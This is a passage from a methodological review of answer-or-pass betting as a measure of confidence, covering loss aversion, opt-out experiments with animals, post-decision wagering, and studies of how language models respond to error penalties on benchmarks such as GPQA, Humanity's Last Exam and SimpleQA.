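For the best stake to vary with confidence, each further increase in the stake has to be less favourable than the last. Under the Brier score, raising the stated confidence c by a small step adds 2(1 − c) times the step if the answer is correct and subtracts 2c times the step if it is wrong. The step has a positive expected value only while c is below p, so the bettor stops at c = p. Some bettors also vary linear stakes because of their own goals. Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of their money, stake the fraction 2p − 1 of it at even odds, which is 40% at p = 0.7 and 98% at p = 0.99.

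*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested linear stakes in a small pilot. Three models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, forecast whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the control runs, the forecasters only predicted success or failure. In the betting runs, they also started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions. The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The size of the stake was more informative.

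| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

About four-fifths of all bets were between 1,001 and 40,000 coins, so the models did not bet all or nothing, although the prompt told them to maximize their final balance. The stakes in a round of 150 predictions could not add up to more than the current balance. To get the highest expected balance from the opening round, a predictor would have put close to the maximum on its ten surest predictions and one coin on each of the rest. Todasco compares Qwen's behaviour to Kelly betting.

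The table overstates how closely stakes followed confidence, because balances and accuracy both grew over the four rounds. The average balance at the start of each round was 1.0, 1.5, 2.6 and 4.3 million coins, while accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, 84% and 87% as the predictors saw results. A predictor that ignored its confidence and divided its balance equally among each round's 150 bets would have staked about 6,700, 10,000, 17,000 and 29,000 coins per bet in the four rounds. Its bets of up to 10,000 coins would have been right 75% to 79% of the time and its larger bets 84% to 87%, not far from the 76% and 89% in the table's middle rows.

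No round had an accuracy of 99%, so growing balances can't explain the largest bets. But four of the six models under prediction answered 90% to 97% of the questions correctly, and a predictor could come close to 99% by betting heavily on those models without assessing the individual question. In one round, Qwen staked one coin on each of its 150 predictions, so those stakes don't show which predictions it trusted. Every bet concerned another model's answer, so the pilot does not measure how well a model judges its own.

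### Forced answers to the passed questions

A pass hides the answer that the model would have given. Suppose models A and B each face 100 bets that pay +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Both answer 60 questions, get 45 of them right and pass on 40, so both score 15 points and their results look identical. The researcher then makes them answer the other 40. Model A gets 10 right, so answering those questions would have lowered its score by 50 points, and it was right to pass on them as a group. Model B gets 30 right, the same 75% accuracy as on the questions it chose to answer, so it was no more likely to fail on the questions it passed on.

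Passing can be the right choice even on a question the model would have got right. At L = 2, the model should pass when p = 0.6, although it would have been right six times in ten. If a calibrated model follows the rule at L = 2, it would have been right on less than two-thirds of the questions it passes, and it will be right on more than two-thirds of those it answers.

A researcher can ask a language model the same question in two separate conversations, allowing a pass in only one. Moon told the models never to pass, and the 12 main models answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly. Models with accuracy this low lose points unless they pass often, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or chooses badly when to answer.

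The forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given in the bet. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models on a set of questions, then asked the same questions in a game that let them decline to answer. Nearly 30% of the answers they gave in the game had changed. The way a study handles such changes affects its conclusions. Moon compared the questions that models passed on with an equal number of questions where P(True) was lowest. Per 100 passes, the models gave up 6.8 more correct answers than they would have by passing on the low-P(True) questions, but two other ways of handling changed answers gave differences of 1.3 and 14.8.

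### Opt-out experiments with animals

Animals can't state a probability, so psychologists who study their confidence have long relied on tests that the animal can decline. *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) describes an influential experiment that Robert Hampton published in 2001. A rhesus monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

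The monkeys declined more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten the picture. They were also more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take, especially after long delays. This difference is expected if monkeys decline when their memory fails, because forced tests include trials they would otherwise have declined.

Foote and Crystal found the same pattern in rats in 2007. The rats judged whether a noise was short or long, for 6 food pellets if right and none if wrong, or declined for 3. These payoffs have a break-even accuracy of 3/6, or one half. With only two possible answers, a rat could match that by guessing, so declining would never earn it more pellets on average. The rats declined anyway, most often on the hardest noises. Their choices therefore vary with difficulty, but don't show whether their confidence was above or below a threshold.

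### Visible difficulty as a rival explanation

An animal might decline hard trials without assessing its own memory or perception. A monkey could learn that long waits tend to end without food, and a rat could learn the same about noises of medium length. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, distinguishes such public information from private access to one's own mental state. A psychologist can predict without searching memory that they will be able to answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, and a friend could predict this equally well. It is harder for anyone else to judge whether the psychologist can recall the title of a particular book.

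Hampton applies the distinction to a 1995 experiment in which a dolphin had to tell a tone of 2,100 hertz from lower ones. The dolphin used a third paddle to escape the trial mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. It may have felt uncertain, or it may have learned to use the third paddle for tones in this range. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the stimuli and checking whether the animal still declines appropriately from the start. Templer and Hampton (2011) used several such tests in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* to answer the criticism that trained monkeys just learn which trials are hard. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2025) report in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that monkeys in later experiments also tended to decline when the researchers had given them no picture to remember.

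A more direct test holds difficulty constant. Suppose an animal is right on 70 of 100 equally hard trials when it can't decline. If it declines 20 because they look hard, it should be right on about 56 of the other 80, still 70%, because the declined trials are no harder than the rest. If it instead declines when its own impression is weak, the 20 will include a larger share of trials it would have got wrong. If 12 of the 20 are such trials, it would be right on 62 of the other 80, or about 78%.

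Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, ran this test with two monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Choosing it gave a sure reward, about 80% as large as the reward for a correct judgement, so the break-even accuracy was roughly 0.8, as in a bet with L = 4. The monkeys didn't know in advance whether the third target would appear, so they had to form a judgement on every trial.

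The monkeys took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they were offered it and turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials without it, at almost every level of difficulty. This advantage remained when the researchers replayed exactly the same pattern of dots. Because the displays were identical, visible difficulty can't explain the advantage, so the choice must have depended on something that varied within the monkey. Recordings from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex support this interpretation. Before the safe option appeared, their activity tended to be at an intermediate level on trials where the monkey later took it, and closer to the level for one direction or the other on trials where the monkey turned it down.

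But an internal signal need not involve any judgement about oneself. Crystal describes a model by Smith and colleagues (2008) in which each possible response has a strength and the strongest is chosen. The strength of declining is constant, while the strengths of the other responses are lower on hard trials. Simulations of the model reproduce both the tendency to decline hard trials and the higher accuracy on chosen tests. The model also accounts for the results of Hampton's trials without a picture.

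The same could happen when a language model chooses between "yes", "no" and "pass". Suppose it always gives "pass" a probability of 0.40 and divides the other 0.60 between the two answers. "Yes" is the most likely reply if the split is 0.58 to 0.02, but "pass" is the most likely if the split is 0.33 to 0.27. The model would then pass when "yes" and "no" have similar probabilities, without comparing any probability with the payoff. These passes would still reflect its uncertainty, but they would not change with the penalty as the break-even rule requires.

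### Tests of visible difficulty with language models

The text of a question contains many signs of difficulty, such as a request for an exact date or a long formula, and a model may have learned from its training text that people hedge on such questions. Ackerman designed the Delegate Game to limit the influence of these signs. The model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt shows how the teammate did on 50 earlier questions, so the teammate's accuracy replaces the break-even point. An earlier test, in which the model had to answer every question, shows which ones it could answer.

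Ackerman measured how well a model's decision to answer could be predicted from whether its forced answer was correct, after removing the part that visible features could explain. These features included the topic, question length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation was at most 0.3 for all 17 models on all four sets of questions. Correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence, since a lucky guess also counts as correct. When Ackerman instead used the spread of probability over the multiple-choice options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models date from early 2024 to August 2025, and the newer ones generally had stronger correlations.

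Visible features of the questions often predicted the decisions as well as these measures did, or better. They also misled the models, since nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation marked questions on which the models did better than average. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better at those.

In a variant without a teammate, models gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong one and could pass. This is an answer-or-pass bet with L = 1. The results were broadly similar to those of the Delegate Game, but visible difficulty predicted the choices better. Ackerman also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. In most comparisons, these ratings followed visible difficulty more closely than decisions in the Delegate Game did. This favours choices over verbal ratings as a measure of confidence,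 but only in the version with a teammate.

Ackerman tested whether models choose "delegate" only because no answer is a strong candidate. He had some models decide whether to delegate first, then see the question again before answering. When models could not pick an answer in the same step, the link between uncertainty and delegation was weaker but generally remained.

Another check follows from Hampton's remark about the friend. If a model's passes reflect how hard a question is for everyone, other models' records should predict those passes about as well as its own record does. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to pass at stated thresholds and then tested this. The model was better at choosing which questions to answer than a policy based on surface features, but no better than a policy based on other models' accuracy or a copy trained on another model's record. Moon therefore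 calls what it learned a "difficulty prior" rather than self-knowledge. In a single training run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model chose questions slightly better with its own record than with another model's.

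## How attitudes to risk and loss move the break-even point

The two-thirds threshold in the Canberra bet holds for a bettor that maximizes its expected points. Such a bettor is risk-neutral, so an even chance of gaining or losing 2 points is worth the same to it as a certain 0. Many people are instead loss-averse, which means that losing an amount matters more to them than gaining the same amount.

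Suppose a lost point weighs k times as much as a gained one. The bettor then values an answer in the Canberra bet at

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2k,

which is above 0 when p is above 2k/(1 + 2k). At k = 1 this is 2/3 again. At k = 2 it is 4/5, so the bettor passes at p = 0.75, although answering would gain it 0.25 points on average. For any penalty L the break-even point is kL/(1 + kL). A bettor with k = 2 that faces a penalty of 2 therefore chooses exactly as a risk-neutral bettor would at a penalty of 4.

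| Weight of losses, k | Break-even at L = 1 | at L = 2 | at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | 50% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% | 96% |

A pass in the Canberra bet could come from a risk-neutral bettor with 60% confidence or a loss-averse one with 75%, and we can't tell which from the pass alone. Loss aversion only raises the threshold, though, so an answer still shows that p is above 2/3, unless the bettor gives losses less weight than gains.

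With k = 2, the calibrated model from the earlier example of 100 questions would answer only the 40 on which it was 95% confident. It would pass on the 30 on which it was 70% confident, which would lower its score by just 3 points. But a researcher who assumed k = 1 would conclude that its confidence on those 30 was below two-thirds.

### Playing for a mark or against a rival

Some bettors care about something other than their average score. Suppose an exam uses the Canberra payoffs, and a candidate with one question left needs one more point to qualify for a course. At p = 0.4, answering loses 0.8 points on average but gives a 40% chance of qualifying, while passing gives no chance. This candidate should answer at any p above 0. A candidate who already has exactly enough points should pass even at p = 0.99, because an extra point wouldn't help and a wrong answer would drop them below the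 qualifying score.

In a competition, a player's choices can fail to reflect confidence at all. Suppose a player is 60% confident on each of ten questions, and a rival has passed on all ten and scored 0. If the player only wants to finish ahead, the best plan is to answer exactly one question, which wins 60% of the time. Answering all ten wins only if at least seven answers are right, which has a probability of 38% if the results are independent. The player therefore answers one question and passes on the other nine, despite being equally confident on all ten.

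### Post-decision wagering

Psychologists ran into the problem of loss aversion when they used bets to measure awareness. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey introduced a method called post-decision wagering in 2007. As Persaud (2009) defines it in *Post-decision wagering*, a person makes a decision, for example about what appeared on a screen, and then bets on it, winning the stake if the decision was correct and losing it if it was wrong. According to the review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, the three researchers reasoned that if people decide better than chance but their bets don't distinguish correct decisions from wrong ones, those people are not aware that their decisions are correct.

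Persaud and his colleagues tested a subject, GY, who had blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they report not seeing. GY chose the high wager after 48% of his correct responses to stimuli in the blind half of his visual field. The researchers considered this no better than chance and took it as evidence that he lacked awareness.

In two of their studies, people bet either £1 or £2 at even odds. The higher stake is better for a risk-neutral person whenever p is above one half, but with k = 2 it is better only when p is above two-thirds. A loss-averse person with k = 2 who is 60% sure of a decision would therefore bet £1 and seem unaware of knowing anything. Schurger and Sher raised this objection about loss aversion in 2008. In the same year, Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris argued that a low wager may show reluctance to gamble on weak evidence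 rather than a lack of awareness.

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, also credit Clifford and his colleagues with the point that some payoffs can make wagers look like those of an unaware person. With stakes of £1 and £2, for example, a risk-neutral person who is always at least slightly confident would bet £2 every time, so the wagers wouldn't separate correct decisions from wrong ones.

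Fleming and Dolan tested the effect of loss aversion with 13 participants, who briefly saw four letters and decided whether they formed a word. The participants then bet either 50p or a larger sum, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. As the larger sum grew, they chose it less often after correct decisions, although they were no worse at recognizing words. So changing the size of the wager could have moved GY's 48% up or down without any change in his awareness.

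In the statistical model that best fitted the choices, losses had an average weight of 2.74, with individual values from 1.94 to 4.53. Using these values as k in the Canberra bet would give an average break-even point of 85%, with individual ones from 80% to 90%. The conversion is rough because the model also let the value of each additional pound change with the amount.

That second feature also matters for bets with points. A fixed k can't explain why people avoided the £10 wager more than the £1 wager, because the possible gain and loss grew together. In the fitted model, the value of gains levels off faster than the pain of losses, so losses count for more relative to gains as stakes rise. Such a bettor would find a bet with payoffs of +100, −200 and 0 less attractive than one with +1, −2 and 0, although a risk-neutral bettor would treat them alike.

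Larger stakes also made wagers on the hardest trials less informative about accuracy. A standard measure of how well those wagers separated correct from wrong decisions, where 0 means no separation, fell from 0.91 with the £1 wager to 0.50 with the £10 wager. Adjusting the threshold can't restore the lost information.

*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) compared wagers with verbal confidence. Students memorized strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. Forty students bet one or two sweets on each judgement, and another 30 reported whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The betting group was right 65% of the time and the reporting group 67%, but the betting group bet only one sweet on 63% of judgements, while the reporting group said they were guessing on 46%.

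Most of the students also stated how much they would pay for a lottery ticket, as a simple test of risk aversion. The more risk-averse the bettors were, the less well their wagers separated correct from wrong judgements. Risk aversion had no significant correlation with how well verbal reports did this, though only 20 students in that group took the test. Wagers were also no better than verbal reports at separating the two, which counts against assuming that the penalty makes a bet the better measure.

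### Guessing in exams

Loss-averse exam candidates may leave a question blank even when guessing would raise their expected mark. With four options and a third of a mark off for a wrong choice, a candidate who weighs losses k times as heavily as gains breaks even when the chance of being right is k/(3 + k), which is 25% at k = 1 and 40% at k = 2. A candidate with k = 2 who has ruled out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right, so they pass and give up an expected gain of a ninth of a mark.

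*To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), by David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel, uses decision theory to examine deductions for wrong answers, and recommends scoring only the number of correct answers. This rule discourages blanks, so scores depend less on candidates' motives and on how well they judge their own uncertainty. That is a good reason to drop deductions from a test of knowledge, but the rule doesn't help measure confidence, because it never gives candidates a reason to pass.

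Katherine Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people practice questions from SAT history tests and varied whether wrong answers lost points. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a small penalty and the task was presented as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men. Baldiga found no difference in their knowledge or confidence, and attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap in skipping. A researcher who inferred confidence from skipped questions would have underestimated the women's confidence, and correcting for risk attitude would have removed less than half of the error.

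People may also give a moral reason for refusing to guess. The forum post *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student who refused on moral grounds to guess on a test, although 30 guesses had only about a 2% chance of lowering his score. He guessed freely on a later exam that had no penalty for wrong answers. The post suggests that he had been afraid of losing points all along. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how hard it is to identify the motive for a pass, even when the person can give a reason.

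### Remedies from experiments with people

As a precaution, researchers can keep the stakes the same for every question. If a bettor's k also stays the same, loss aversion moves the threshold equally for every question, and the bettor still answers the questions it is surest about. But the researcher doesn't learn where the threshold lies. Comparisons between people are also unreliable, since the weights in Fleming and Dolan's experiment differed between people by a factor of more than two.

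Repeating the question at several penalties locates the switch from answering to passing more precisely, but it can't separate k from p. The bettor switches when kL equals the odds of being right. A switch at L = 2 therefore fits both a risk-neutral bettor (k = 1) with p = 2/3, whose odds are 2 to 1, and a bettor with k = 2 and p = 0.8, whose odds are 4 to 1.

To separate them, the researcher can offer the same payoffs on a random draw with a known chance of winning. If a bettor accepts an 80% chance of winning at penalties up to 2 but declines at higher penalties, its k is 2. A switch at L = 2 on the Canberra question then implies p = 0.8. This correction works only if k is the same for both sets of bets. In four experiments, Walasek and Stewart (2014, *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*) produced loss aversion, equal weighting or a greater weight on gains by varying the range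 of gains and losses that people saw. The known draws should therefore use the same range of payoffs as the questions.

Some researchers tell participants to bet more boldly. *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence* describes an experiment in which participants were told that they could bet high every time and should do so even on a vague hunch. This instruction may offset loss aversion, but it may also produce high bets that have little to do with confidence.

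Another approach is to remove the losses. In the version of the Canberra bet that rewards passing, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a pass 2/3, so nobody's score can fall. But a person may think of the 2/3 as already theirs and see a wrong answer as losing it. Answering then means risking a loss of 2/3 for a gain of 1/3, so the break-even point is still 2k/(1 + 2k). *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* reports three experiments on this kind of framing. Participants imagined a test and indicated how certain they would have to be before answering, and the results supported the hypothesis that the way a scoring rule is presented affects guessing.

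Even without losses, a bettor may be risk-averse because it values each further point less than the one before. For example, if a bettor values a score at its square root, a sure 2/3 of a point is worth about 0.82 to it, so it answers only when p is above about 82%.

Paying in chances to win a single prize deals with both problems. Dienes and Seth call their version no-loss gambling. Thirty students judged letter strings as before, then bet either on their judgement or on one of two shuffled cards, only one of which was worth a sweet. Either bet could win one sweet, with no risk of losing any. However much a student valued the sweet, the better bet was the one more likely to win it. The students bet on the cards only 28% of the time, and their risk aversion was almost uncorrelated with how well their bets separated correct from wrong judgements.

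With two cards, the threshold is one half. Dienes and Seth suggest other combinations, such as two winning cards and one losing card. The latter would give a threshold of two-thirds, the same as in the Canberra bet, without requiring the bettor to be risk-neutral.

Economists also use lottery chances to elicit exact probabilities. Under the binarized scoring rule, a person reports a probability and receives a chance of winning a prize that depends on the report and the outcome. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do report honestly. They told students the probability that a randomly selected urn was red and then asked them to report that probability, so the honest answer was known in advance.

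All the students were told that an accurate report would maximize their chance of winning $8. When the experimenters also showed the exact chances of winning with each report, 41.5% of reports differed from the stated probability, compared with 21.7% when they didn't. The false reports tended to be closer to 50% than the stated probability was, and risk aversion didn't predict them.

The payoffs show why a false report could be tempting. With a true probability of 80%, reporting 80% gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%, which raises the chance for a blue urn by 15 percentage points and lowers the overall chance by only one, to 83%. Some students reported 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance either way. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports to 32.5%, still well above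 the rate when no numbers were shown.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, a reanalysis of the original data, confirms the pull towards the centre. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular belief-elicitation methods discourage honest reports. An answer-or-pass bet may not suffer from the same bias, because the model makes a choice instead of reporting a number. But the treatment that worked best for Danz and colleagues, hiding the payoffs, can't be used here, because the model needs to know the payoffs to choose between answering and passing.

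### Risk attitudes of language models

Points in a prompt only describe a goal to a language model. The model doesn't receive them, and no balance carries over to its next conversation, though points used as rewards in training do change a model. A model's k therefore summarizes its choices and isn't evidence that losses matter to it. A loss-averse person who passes at 75% may be acting sensibly on a real preference, but the same pass is a mistake for a model whose prompt tells it to maximize its expected score.

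A model might still choose as if it were loss-averse because it learned from text by people who are. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tests language models for framing effects psychologists have found in people, and proposes that models acquire these biases along with human language. The effects depended on how the prompt described the scenario and the choices, so a value of k measured with a story about investments may not apply to a quiz.

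The points may also have little influence at all. Wang and colleagues found that varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100 had a negligible effect on whether models answered. A model with 2/3 confidence that answers at L = 100 would need a k below 0.02, meaning that it gave a lost point less than a fiftieth of the weight of a gained one. It seems more plausible that the model didn't use the penalty in its choice than that it had an extreme taste for risk.

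*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) gave several models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. With a direct prompt, all of them appeared risk-neutral. An aggressive prompt made their answers more risk-taking and a cautious one made them more risk-averse, and models trained to follow instructions changed more. The risk-neutral result therefore depends partly on the prompt. The test was also a questionnaire, so the models described their preferences instead of making bets.

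Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, looked for risk attitudes that persist across tasks. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, steered a drone, assessed patients' urgency and allocated investments. In each task they rated the risk, then chose among options ranging from cautious to bold. Having a separate risk rating helps distinguish a model that underestimates a danger from one that recognizes it and acts boldly anyway.

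Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues regard it as an exception, but it is a substantial part of the evidence because they tested only six models. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two rankings. How strongly a model's choices responded to perceived risk also varied across tasks.

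These results can't be used to correct answer-or-pass bets. A stable ranking may show that one model is more cautious than another, but converting a switch at L = 2 into a probability requires a numerical value of k for that model and that kind of prompt. The experiment also measured responses to danger, not how heavily a model weighs a lost point.

A researcher can instead measure the threshold within the bet by telling the model the probability that an answer is correct, as Moon did. If a model starts answering at a stated 80% in the Canberra bet, 80% is a better estimate of its threshold than two-thirds. The estimate applies to ordinary questions only if the model uses its own confidence in the same way as it uses a probability stated in the prompt.

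Ackerman's Delegate Game, like the cards in no-loss gambling, needs no correction. Only the team's correct answers count, so the model should choose whichever of the two players is more likely to be right, whatever its attitude to risk.

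## Whether models pass more often when errors cost more

To test whether a model passes more often as the penalty for errors rises, a researcher states the scoring in the prompt, asks the same questions at several penalties and counts the passes. If the model follows the break-even rule, its coverage at each penalty L is the share of questions on which its confidence is above L/(1 + L). The calibrated model from the earlier example should answer 100 questions at L = 0, 70 at L = 2 and 40 at L = 9.

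The amount that coverage should fall as the penalty rises depends on the model's confidence, which the researcher doesn't know. A model with 99.9% confidence in its answers to easy sums should still answer them all at L = 100, where the break-even accuracy is 99%. A model whose confidence in each answer is either 100% or close to zero should have the same coverage at L = 1 as at L = 9. Flat coverage therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the penalty, and a model whose coverage falls may still be passing on the wrong questions or on too few. Researchers need a second point of comparison, such as the always-pass score, the model's stated confidence, or a payoff for which the best choice is the same at any level of confidence.

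### Changing the points on multiple-choice questions

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, researchers at National Taiwan University and the software company Appier tested three models from 2024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They told each model how many points it would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a pass, which always scored 0. They instructed it to maximize its score, reason first, and then reply with the letter of an option or with N to pass. The table shows the share of questions each model passed on.

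| Points for right and wrong | Break-even accuracy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1 | 100% | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 and −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 and −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 and −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 and −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

All three models passed more often when errors were more expensive, but only Claude's passing changed by more than a few percentage points.

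The top row is the clearest test because it requires no estimate of confidence. A right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so a model can never gain by answering, yet the models still answered between 58% and 94% of the questions. In the bottom three rows, even a random choice among four options has a positive expected score, so a model should never pass, but the models passed on 1% to 6% of the questions. The models therefore made both kinds of error, but answering when they should have passed was much more common.

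In the second and third rows, the right number of passes depends on which questions the model can answer correctly. When the prompt mentioned neither points nor refusal, GPT-4o got about 52% of the questions right, and the other two models got 56% to 57%. That is far below the 89% needed to break even when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8. Even with this payoff in the prompt, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.2 points per question, while passing every time would have scored 0.

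The researchers also measured how much the scores of six models improved when the prompt stated the points. On GPQA, with 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average rose from −3.66 to −3.47. This is weak evidence that the models chose well which questions to pass on, because when answers lose points on average, even random passes raise the score. Passing on a random 5% of the questions would have helped as much.

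Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, is more convincing. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, its answers averaged almost exactly 0 points when the prompt didn't state the scoring, so passing at random would not have changed the average. When the prompt did state the scoring, the average rose to 0.12, so Claude was probably passing on questions where its answers were worse than usual.

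Two models trained to reason at length did little better on GPQA. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports results for a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer and took away 8 for a wrong one. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged −1.69 points when the prompt didn't include the scoring rule and −1.74 when it did. DeepSeek-R1 improved from −1.68 to −1.41 when the rule was included. Both models got about 70% of the questions right, so they too would have scored higher by always passing.

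A control experiment replaced the science questions with a gamble. The prompt described four identical boxes, one containing a prize, and offered the same six payoffs for opening a box or leaving them all closed. Across 100 rewordings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro left the boxes closed 93% to 100% of the time at the three payoffs where opening a box loses points on average, and 0% to 8% of the time at the other three.

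The models could therefore use the payoff when the chance of success was obvious from the prompt. On GPQA, they had to estimate that chance themselves. But the gamble is an easy case, because a 25% chance is far below the break-even points of 80%, 89% and 100%, so the result doesn't show that the models could place the threshold accurately.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang and colleagues used a much wider range of penalties, from 0.1 to 100, in a test they call RiskEval. These penalties correspond to break-even accuracies of 9% to 99%. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. For Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, they used 128 questions at each penalty.

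The prompt described the model as a careful expert test-taker and gave the scoring as +1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. It asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. Wang and colleagues report that the models answered almost all the questions at every penalty. The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is reasonable, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

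The researchers' first measure, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which the model made the choice that the break-even rule recommends for its stated confidence. At L = 9, for example, the threshold is 90%, so a model that states 70% confidence is consistent only if it passes.

Policy consistency counts a narrow miss and a wide one equally. The second measure, normalized regret, takes the size of the miss into account:

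normalized regret = |c − t| if the choice is inconsistent, and 0 otherwise,

where c is the stated confidence and t the break-even accuracy. At L = 9, answering with a stated confidence of 70% has a normalized regret of 0.2, and answering at 88% has one of 0.02. This is the regret from the earlier formula divided by 1 + L, which makes results at different penalties comparable. Both measures are averages over all the questions.

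On Humanity's Last Exam, policy consistency at penalties of 10 or more ranged from 12% to 62% across the ten models. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 |
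| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.174 |

Since the models rarely passed, most of their inconsistent choices were answers they gave when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 68% at these penalties, and only 0.5% of its choices followed the rule.

The two measures can rank models differently. Qwen3-Next-Thinking broke the rule about half the time, but its regret was small because its stated confidence was usually close to the thresholds, which start at 91%. GPT-5-nano had the largest regret because it stated the lowest confidence and still answered.

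Both measures use a model's stated confidence whether or not it is accurate, so overconfidence can improve a model's scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency in the table, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 73 percentage points on average. A high score can therefore mean that a model acts on its stated confidence, or that it overstates its confidence enough to justify its choices.

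A model with low consistency can still choose reasonably. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% at penalties of 10 or more, and its choices followed the rule only 2% of the time. But its average score was slightly above zero, and slightly higher than if it had followed its stated confidence. Its stated confidence was too low, and answering was a reasonable choice.

This defence fails for Humanity's Last Exam, where all ten models scored far below zero at the high penalties and would have done better by always passing. Wang and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which told the models to pass if they were not confident enough, but it made almost no difference. Reminding the models that they could pass was therefore not enough, although both prompts also asked for the model's "best answer", which may encourage answering.

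### Rewards for passing on short factual questions

Kalai and colleagues found a clearer response when they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, which are not multiple-choice. They told the models that a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer scored 0, and a pass scored 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, depending on the prompt. These pass rewards are equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

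The models passed more often as the reward rose, and the results at L = 1 show that they chose when to pass with some skill. Scores in the table use the penalty scale, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The second column is calculated from the accuracy at L = 0, where the models were told to give their best guess on every question.

| Model | Accuracy at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 if it answered everything | Score with no rule in the prompt | Score with the rule in the prompt |
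|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

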